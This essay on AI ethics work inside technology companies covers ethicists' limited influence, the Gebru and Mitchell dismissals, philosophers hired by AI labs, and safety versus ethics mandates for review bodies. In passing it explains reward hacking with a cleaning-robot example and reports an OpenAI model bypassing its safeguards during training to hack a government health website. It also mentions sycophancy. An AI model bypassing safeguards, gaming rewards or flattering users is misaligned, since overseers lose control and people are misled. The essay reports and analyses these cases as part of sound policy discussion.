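A good report can fail to change what a company does. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried in 2026 to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. About 250 colleagues signed a related petition. Google signed a deal anyway, by Turner's account without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance,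 and he resigned. Turner warns that readers cannot verify what he writes about private conversations, and Google's managers might describe the episode differently. If his account is right, the proposal changed nothing at Google. It was not ethics washing, since Google did not advertise it, but it would have become ethics washing if the company had cited it as proof of careful deliberation.

An ethicist may privately talk a product manager out of a harmful feature without anyone outside the company learning that the feature existed. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, note that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch. Even when an ethicist has changed a decision, outsiders see only conference talks and a job title, and may reasonably suspect ethics washing. A company that has never stopped anything can meanwhile hint that it has. One remedy would be to log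 every objection and the resulting decision at the time, and let an outside auditor publish the totals. Publishing totals such as "nine objections, three launches changed, one abandoned" would reveal no trade secrets.

### What ethics staff told researchers

No company routinely publishes such totals, so the best evidence comes from interviews with ethics staff. Metcalf and colleagues did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people from established technology companies, nearly all of whom had some responsibility for ethics. Most had technical backgrounds, a few had business or social science degrees, and one came from the humanities.

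Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs that shaped the work. The first is that the industry's talented people are the right ones to solve its problems. The second is that social problems have technical solutions, which leads companies to look for checklists and software that will deal with ethics once and for all. The third is that the market limits what a company can do. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. Where these beliefs prevail, an ethicist can fairly easily propose a bias-detection tool but will struggle to ask whether the company should be in that business at all.

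Four years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may leave out the people with the most to report.

Colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff in principle, but trouble began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model. Performance targets were another obstacle, because companies judged people on revenue and user numbers, and prevented harm was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that the staff relied on in place of formal authority, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A director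 at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Some staff coped by changing their vocabulary. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This is sensible when a fairer product is also a better one, but it doesn't help when the right advice is to drop the product. Several interviewees recalled a case where the best solution was not to use AI for the feature.

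Ali and colleagues conclude that "ethics washing" is too simple a description. Ethics staff changed products, but inconsistently, depending on personal relationships and which managers cared. Ethics staff also faced personal risks. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and had no protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

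*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where "RAI" stands for responsible AI, reaches a similar conclusion through observation. In 2023, its researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one technology organisation, and followed four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that staff resistance to using them was a more pressing problem. The study covers only one organisation, so it proves little about others, but it suggests that better tools will not make up for a lack of authority.

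### Gebru, Mitchell and the teams that closed

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru as evidence of the risk. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both computer scientists, led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which Google was itself building. The paper covers the energy these models use, the biases they learn and how easily people mistake their fluent text for understanding.

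Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group, sharply criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. In December Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

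Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google had often approved papers on equally short notice.

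Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had used software to search her correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

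The two sides disagree about the paper's quality and about how each woman left. But even on Google's account, managers could block research on a technology the company was developing, and the authors could not appeal to an independent body. Google promised to clarify its review process, and put Marian Croak, an engineer and vice-president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. The paper appeared in March 2021 without Google's approval and became one of the best-known in AI ethics.

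Other companies cut or disbanded their ethics teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall, and it kept Crampton's office. Both accounts could be true, because a central office can grow while a product team loses the only colleague who understood both the policy and the product. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

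The field has become more professional since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies describe individual enthusiasts who improvised. Those since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, mandatory audits and established procedures for testing fairness. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets, which partly answers the complaint about targets in Ali and colleagues' interviews.

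More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues report that companies still give ethics work a lower priority than developing AI. The review found that teams were short of staff, that jobs in design, policy and work with users were often insecure, and that start-ups had even fewer resources for ethics work than large companies. Regulation was one of the better ways to get funding, because directors already listened to legal departments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but they still criticize the industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is staff accounts of their work rather than evidence of what happened to the products.

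The philosophers hired in 2026 do different work from the teams that closed. Gebru and Mitchell published research that could embarrass their employer, while Askell and Carlsmith help make the product. Shaping a model used by millions of people probably affects more of them than publishing a critical paper does. But the job does not include public criticism, and the company can praise this work without inviting such criticism.

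### The argument over the 2026 hires

Critics of the hiring make a broader case than ethics washing alone:

1. Companies gain a better reputation by employing respected philosophers, whether or not they listen to them.
2. Philosophers whose salaries come from a company will hold back their criticism of it.
3. Every philosopher who joins a company leaves one fewer independent scholar.

Conclusion: The hiring weakens public scrutiny of AI.

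Some critics put this far more harshly. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, gave a talk in April titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI and what to do about it*. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) places the new hires in a long history of philosophical "sell-outs" who defend the rich and powerful.

Premise 1 is plausible. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* summarises the suspicion that hiring philosophers advertises both a company's commitment to safety and models advanced enough to deserve serious people's attention. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also used philosophers' prestige. Akyol reports that Altman said the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" on the principles behind ChatGPT, while according to The Week, the company employed them. Consulting hundreds of philosophers is much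 easier than employing them, and neither would show that OpenAI changed any of its principles as a result.

El Destape's *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA* cites the Pentagon dispute as evidence for premise 2, saying that none of Silicon Valley's philosophers joined the public discussion. They may have argued inside their companies, and employees often cannot discuss a contract publicly. The Chilean philosopher Camilo Pino told El Destape that companies hire most of these people for ethics washing and give them technical goals, such as getting chatbots to recognise what they do not know. His example weakens his point, because a philosopher who gets a chatbot to admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer has changed how it behaves, which could be important to someone using a medical assistant. Pino's point is stronger if he means that such work does not affect the company's business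 decisions.

Premise 3 is the weakest as it stands. Luciano Floridi, who was due to sit on Google's 2019 council, calls the departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) calls this "obviously nonsense", because there are far more people with philosophy doctorates than academic jobs. Robert Long, who leads an AI wellbeing non-profit, told Observer that the new posts are unlikely to change the job market much by themselves. A university that loses one ethicist can probably find another within months, though perhaps not one who understands language models as well.

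Company money may reduce ethicists' independence even if they stay at universities. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies are the buyers and university ethics laboratories the suppliers. Shevlin discloses on his CV that in 2022, four years before he joined DeepMind, he received a personal gift of $50,000 from Google for work on language models and empathy. Nothing suggests that the gift affected his conclusions. But if such gifts are common, counting the philosophers who remain at universities will overstate how many are independent.

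Akyol has a different worry, which would apply even to a fully independent philosopher. Companies find it easier to reward people who implement principles than people who ask why those principles were chosen and by whom. Over time, the daily work could turn thinkers into what Akyol calls "hinkers", who make an existing framework run more smoothly. Akyol presents this as a risk, not a description of anyone named in the essay. The risk seems real and fits what Metcalf and colleagues heard in 2019. Still, whoever drafts a constitution has to choose between principles, which is hard to do without questioning some of them.

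Defenders mostly point to the people hired and the work they do. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies are hiring "people who probe the issues", not publicists. Godfrey-Smith supervised Shevlin's doctorate, so he knows at least one of the hires well but is hardly a neutral judge. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at the University of Dundee, is more cautious in the university's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026). He thinks that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI is overselling it, but that Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows the question is no longer just academic.

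Hiring excellent philosophers does not refute the charge of ethics washing, since a company can ignore them as easily as mediocre ones. Critics do not prove the charge by showing that a company benefits from the publicity, because it would also benefit if the philosophers were changing its decisions. The defenders have the better case on model behaviour, because Askell's team writes the document that Anthropic trains Claude on, and it is hard to believe that the result would be the same without them. Neither side has produced much evidence on whether philosophers affect what companies build and sell.

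The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies misuse ethics when they treat it as a performance, but that scholars and policymakers make a related mistake when they dismiss moral philosophy because companies have misused it. Moral philosophy can be used to examine whether any practice is justified, including self-regulation. Bietti is right to warn against dismissing it, because the charge of ethics washing is itself a moral criticism, and someone who says that a company should obey a law instead of its own principles still needs a reason to think that the law is just.

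In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) adds that people can use criticism of AI to hide their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. This is a fair criticism of users and voters who reward such products, but they have far less say over a model than the company that trains it.

### Making criticism from inside possible

Akyol reports that Floridi's remedy is to let philosophers hold posts at a university and a company at the same time, as long as they keep the university chair and the right to publish and dissent. Each of these protections addresses a different weakness.

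| Protection | What it would help with | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Managers blocking embarrassing research | Classing the findings as confidential |
| Reporting line to the board | A product manager ignoring an objection | Consulting the ethicist only after the decision |
| Protection from dismissal | Retaliation against one person | Closing the whole team |
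| Outside funding | Dependence on the company's salary | Restricting access to products and data |

A right to publish would have helped Gebru most. Such a right needs a short list of permitted reasons for refusal (such as security or a customer's privacy), a deadline for giving them, and an appeal to someone outside the research division. Publication alone would not have changed Google's Pentagon deal, because Turner had trouble getting managers to act on a proposal they already had.

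Metcalf and colleagues found companies unsure where ethics staff should report. Some favoured an executive who oversees internal work, such as the chief technical officer, while others favoured one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief executive or chief lawyer. A technical officer knows the launch schedule but is also responsible for meeting it. A lawyer may notice a risk to the company sooner than a harm that creates no liability. If ethics staff could also report directly to the board, they could take a serious objection past either executive, preferably to a committee that can delay a launch. They would still need a place in the product team to influence the small choices that never reach directors.

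A company could protect ethicists from dismissal by giving them fixed terms, as some outside advisers have, and requiring a board committee to confirm any reason for ending a term early. Google could still have dismissed Mitchell for breaking security rules, but the committee, rather than her managers, would have judged whether she had. This arrangement would not have protected Microsoft's ethics and society team, because the company abolished the posts. A contract could cover that too, by guaranteeing a year or two of pay and the right to publish unfinished work if the team closes.

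A researcher employed by a university can criticise a launch without risking their salary but, like any outsider, sees only what the company allows. As Parviainen points out, the university may also take money from the same company, so whoever funds the researcher should have no AI company among its large donors. Deng and colleagues found proposals for external whistleblowing channels to use when internal ones fail, but say it is still unclear who would support them.

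Shevlin's posts at DeepMind and Cambridge resemble the arrangement Floridi wants, and they suit an established scholar with another job to return to. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no second post, and some were too junior to tell a team to cancel a launch. A guaranteed salary and the right to appeal to the board would help them more than the freedom to publish.

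## Whether ethics or safety should frame the work

A right to appeal to the board does little for an ethicist if the committee that hears the appeal thinks ethics is outside its mandate, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might well think. Anthropic's list of expertise for its trustees includes AI safety but not ethics.

More safety committees may follow. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that under the accord each company should have an independent board-level committee that receives audit reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to systems. An ethicist on such a committee would read a lot about these threats but might never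 review whether a product treats people fairly.

### Where the two fields came from

AI safety began with philosophers' warnings about human extinction, but engineers soon gave it a more practical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits much of this to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by six researchers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei. It set out five problems, which are easy to picture with a cleaning robot:

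- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot rewarded for seeing no dirt covers its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot check every room, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** a robot that learns by trial and error must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** a robot trained in offices makes dangerous mistakes in a factory.

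The field also owes a lot to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made preventing human extinction one of its priorities.

AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory, and research on how technology and society affect each other. The field gained momentum, as Bo and colleagues describe, when systems already in use began to visibly harm people. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences started that year.

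Ethics and safety researchers may explain the same failure differently. If a bank's model rejects too many Black loan applicants, a safety researcher will probably look for a badly specified objective or a flaw in the training data. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the bank's objective serves, and how decades of unequal lending affected the data.

Each field also has subjects that the other barely touches. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers did most of the research on people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, the environmental harms of AI, and management by algorithm. Safety researchers did most of the research on AI agents that collude or improve themselves, and on models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an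 answer. Ethics researchers often worked directly with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did.

### Which harms should come first

Many ethics researchers object to the attention that catastrophic risks receive. Their argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Money, talent and political attention for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
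2. Talk of catastrophe draws a large share of them.
3. People whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups, therefore get less help.

Conclusion: Companies and governments should stop putting speculative catastrophes first.

Many safety researchers reason from the size and permanence of the possible harm:

1. Very capable AI systems could cause harm that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
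2. The chance of this is too high to ignore.
3. Protections have to be ready before the harm happens, because nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards.

Conclusion: Preventing such harm should have priority.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took the first side, in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies with a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that they should come first, because priority also depends on how much the extra work would achieve.

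Suppose $10 million of safety research would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in ten million, saving 100 lives on average. If spending the same money on fixing known errors in hospital software would save 300 lives, the software should come first. But if the research would lower the chance by one in a million, it would save 1,000 lives on average and should come first instead. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell those two reductions apart, so careful people who agree on almost everything else can disagree about the priority. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, also count the generations that extinction would prevent, which makes their totals so large that even a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh any present harm.

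The distraction argument also has an uncertain step, premise 2. Talk of catastrophe might draw money away from work on bias, or it might bring in money that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI's harms.

### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute became very public in March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the companies did not pause.

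The first work the letter cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded, its authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these. They wanted regulators to deal with harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

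Both groups said that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they proposed different replacements. The letter gave independent experts a large part in writing and auditing the safety rules. The ethics researchers wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. They also warned against leaving the decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. So besides disagreeing about which harms matter, the two groups disagreed about whether people should take part because of their expertise or because the technology affects them.

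The reply was unfair in one respect, because the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs and called for companies to be liable for harm. The word "imaginary" is also harder to defend now. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes how an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health website, an incident that became public in September 2026. The reply's warning about concentrated power looks better now than in 2023, because investors valued Anthropic alone at about $2 trillion when it listed.

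The Future of Life Institute has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice that addressed present and future harms together. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 opposes concentrating power in unaccountable institutions and refers to protecting people's dignity.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

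*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Two took place in the United States and one was split between the United States and Britain, all in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, with a short introduction to each story. Others read about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

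The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and the rating for immediate harms by 0.18. The distraction argument predicts that the rating for immediate harms would fall. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Overall, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

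This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about funders and boards. A survey respondent can worry more about everything at once, but a foundation that gives $10 million to one project cannot give the same money to another, and a board that spends its whole meeting on cyberattacks has no time left for fairness. To test for these trade-offs, somebody would have to follow budgets and agendas over several years.

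### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the safety and ethics fields are by looking at coauthorship. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then took the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together.

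By their count, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same category. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers' labels were shuffled at random.

The other results suggest a less sharp split. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on very few people. But the figure was still 86.4% with the labels shuffled, so almost any division of the network would show nearly the same concentration. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five links of each other, a smaller share than for pairs that crossed the fields. And although the two fields are separate in who works with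 whom, 51% of the 4,564 researchers had worked on both subjects, by the study's own keywords.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about the other field. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read 3,536 of their papers and give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflected how seriously a paper dealt with the other field's positions, and the integration score how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 or more as high, they sorted the papers into four modes:

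| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | Researchers avoid divisive arguments and get on with their work | Stereotypes about the other field survive |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | The fields can present a united front to regulators | Problems that belong to both go unnoticed |
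| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Researchers work on shared problems and state where they disagree | Compromise may weaken a justified criticism |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Hidden assumptions come into the open | Arguments turn into personal attacks |

Most papers (95.4%) were disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%) but somewhat less likely to attempt bridging (1.19% against 2.14%).

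To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two coders agree on 80% of papers when chance would give 60%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Kappa between the two researchers and the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but those figures partly reflect how persuasive its reasons were, so the first pair is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

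The main finding would still hold if 5% of the papers the model labelled disengaged were mislabelled, since about 91% of all papers would still be disengaged. But the number of papers in the other three modes would roughly double, so comparisons among those modes are much less reliable.

The 95.4% figure also does not measure hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores do not show whether an author refused to discuss them or was writing about something unrelated. Someone who writes about how well a model performs on noisy data may have no reason to mention racial injustice.

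The two researchers found many problems that the fields could work on together. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether tests measure what they are meant to, how governments should oversee models, and how criminals misuse them. They overlap most directly on whose values a system should follow. Safety researchers have built methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers have spent years asking whose preferences to use and which ones. Another shared problem is that a safeguard from one field can cause the harm that the other studies. For example, filters that remove abusive language can make a model treat marginalised groups worse.

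### A companion chatbot under two mandates

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It has tested the chatbot on 20,000 people for three months. The chatbot encouraged one user to hurt himself. Surveys suggest that 7.5% of users now see their friends less often, compared with 2.5% of similar people who did not have the chatbot. A review body has to decide whether to allow the launch, and its mandate is either to prevent severe harm or to protect people's dignity and fair treatment.

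| | Mandate to prevent severe harm | Mandate to protect dignity and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence requested | Attempts to make the chatbot encourage self-harm or help a criminal; rates of serious incidents; tests of age checks | Interviews with lonely, bereaved and disabled users; quality of answers for different groups; what the company does with intimate conversations |
| Experts called | Security testers, machine-learning researchers, psychiatrists | Ethicists, sociologists, privacy lawyers, users and their families |
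| Likely grounds for refusal | Too many serious incidents, or safeguards that testers can easily get past | A chatbot that declares its love to sell subscriptions, or that serves some groups much worse |
| What the body might miss | A gradual loss of friendships | A rare, dangerous failure that appears only when somebody tries to cause it |

If the trial's rates held for a million users, there would be about 50 dangerous conversations every three months, and 50,000 people would see less of their friends because of the product. The estimate of 50 is based on a single case, so it isn't reliable, but it is good enough for this comparison. A body with the first mandate would concentrate on the dangerous conversations. If the engineers fixed that problem, the body would have no reason to stop the launch, because losing touch with a friend is not a severe harm, however many people it happens to.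 A body with the second mandate would give much more attention to the 50,000 people who see less of their friends.

The frame also affects how people describe the same behaviour. Suppose a user complains that her sister never calls, and the chatbot agrees that the sister is selfish. In the categories used by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, a safety researcher would classify this as sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, and might measure it with a thousand invented complaints. An ethics researcher would classify it as emotional over-reliance and might ask users how their family relationships had changed. The invented complaints could show how often the chatbot flatters people, but researchers would have to ask users to learn whether they had stopped calling their sisters. Technical researchers valued research on people less in the survey by Bo and colleagues, so a safety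 body might never ask.

One body would demand some safeguards that the other would find troubling. To prevent suicides, the first might require the company to scan every conversation for signs of distress and alert a human reviewer. The second might object that reviewers would then read people's most private thoughts. Neither mandate includes a way to weigh a life saved against the privacy of a million people.

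A dignity mandate can also go too far. A widower may know that the chatbot is a machine, enjoy talking to it every evening and see his friends as often as before. If the body blocks the product because it considers the relationship undignified, it is protecting him from something he knowingly chose. The case for refusal is much stronger when the chatbot deceives people or makes them feel guilty for leaving.

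### From safety to security and standards

Governments have also changed how they frame their work on AI. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle.

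Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). However, its original 2023 remit included bias and misinformation, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, saw the new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses that could create their own security risks.

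Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried most about immediate harms, including bias, but they may still have wanted a different organisation to deal with bias. The new name meant a move towards harms caused by a criminal or an enemy, which usually excludes bias. It was not a move from present problems to future ones, since fraud and child abuse are immediate harms too.

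Research on loss of control continued after the renaming. In February 2026 the department (DSIT) announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that £27 million was available for an alignment project led by the institute. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million. Kyle's letter gave no budget for the work on bias, so these announcements don't show whether it lost money as a result.

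The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would test for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, promote American innovation, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw this as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The center's duties support that reading, because a body that has to help an industry compete will find it harder to recommend that the industry wait.

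The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that an order of September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", although for now the order defines both as the same technology. The opening description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

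DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* shows that Australia has kept an AI Safety Institute, while the international network that includes Britain's institute now has "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" in its title. An ethicist invited to join a "safety" body should therefore read its list of duties before worrying about its title. The British change mattered because it removed bias from the institute's duties, but the second American change seems to have mattered very little.

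### Four possible mandates

A company that sets up a review body could give it a safety mandate, an ethics mandate or both, or it could set up a separate body for each.

The best argument for a safety mandate is that safety is easier to measure and enforce. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among engineers that they can't tell from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. If the company instead sets a limit of 50 dangerous conversations per million users, engineers know what to change, managers know whether they have met the limit, and an auditor can check.

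This is true of some harms but not of the whole field. Loss of control is a central concern of AI safety and one of the hardest things to measure. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher now at Anthropic, and a colleague found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a statement might be responding to something simpler, such as the word "not". Some fairness problems, meanwhile, are easy to measure. If the chatbot misses signs of distress in 5% of English conversations and 15% of Spanish ones, the board can set a limit on the gap.

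Good measurements also don't ensure that anyone acts on them. The American centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but no company or agency is legally required to listen to them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. In June 2026, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In November, the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A modest ethics body that can delay a launch would affect a company more than an excellent safety laboratory that can only write reports.

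The main weakness of a safety mandate is that it hides choices about values, as the slide on the medical assistant's "tolerance" did. Someone has to decide that self-harm is severe and loneliness is not, and that harm to users counts as much as harm to strangers. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons for each limit and having people outside the engineering team review them.

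An ethics mandate puts those choices in the open. It can also cover everything a safety mandate does, since endangering people is unethical. But it is vague, as is a mission to benefit humanity, and a body that cannot say what would count as failure will find it hard to refuse anything. Its members may also lack the technical knowledge to notice a dangerous ability in a model. An ethics mandate therefore needs a budget for hiring security testers and specific tests, such as a ban on the chatbot pretending to be human or a limit on how much its performance may vary between languages.

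Two separate bodies would let each group of experts work in its own way and refuse a product on its own grounds. The ethics body would set its own agenda, so a crisis over cyberattacks could not displace its work on fairness. Britain has roughly this arrangement, with security at the institute and bias elsewhere in the department. But the bodies may end up very unequal, and if only one has legal authority, a company can obey it and ignore the other. Two vetoes would also block more acceptable products. If each body wrongly rejects one acceptable product in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they will reject 19% of acceptable products. The worst problem is that neither body would be responsible for resolving conflicts between them. If one orders the company to scan every conversation and the other forbids it, a manager at the company will probably decide.

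A joint body would have to settle that conflict itself. Its members could ask the engineers whether a program on the user's phone could detect distress without sending the conversation to anyone, an option that either body alone might have missed. This is the best argument for a joint mandate, and it is consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's findings about safeguards that interfere with each other.

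The danger of a joint mandate is that one field takes over. At a conference meant to unite the two fields, one researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". In a company, safety researchers will often have closer ties to the engineers, and a possible catastrophe will sound more urgent than a gap between languages. An ethicist who is alone among six safety researchers might end up working on safety, even if the mandate formally covers both fields.

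The company could guard against this by writing a mandate that reserves places for both kinds of expertise and requires every product to pass two tests, one for severe harm and one for dignity and fairness. A good result on the first could not make up for a bad result on the second. If the body still approved the companion chatbot, it would have to record why it was acceptable for 50,000 people to see less of their friends.
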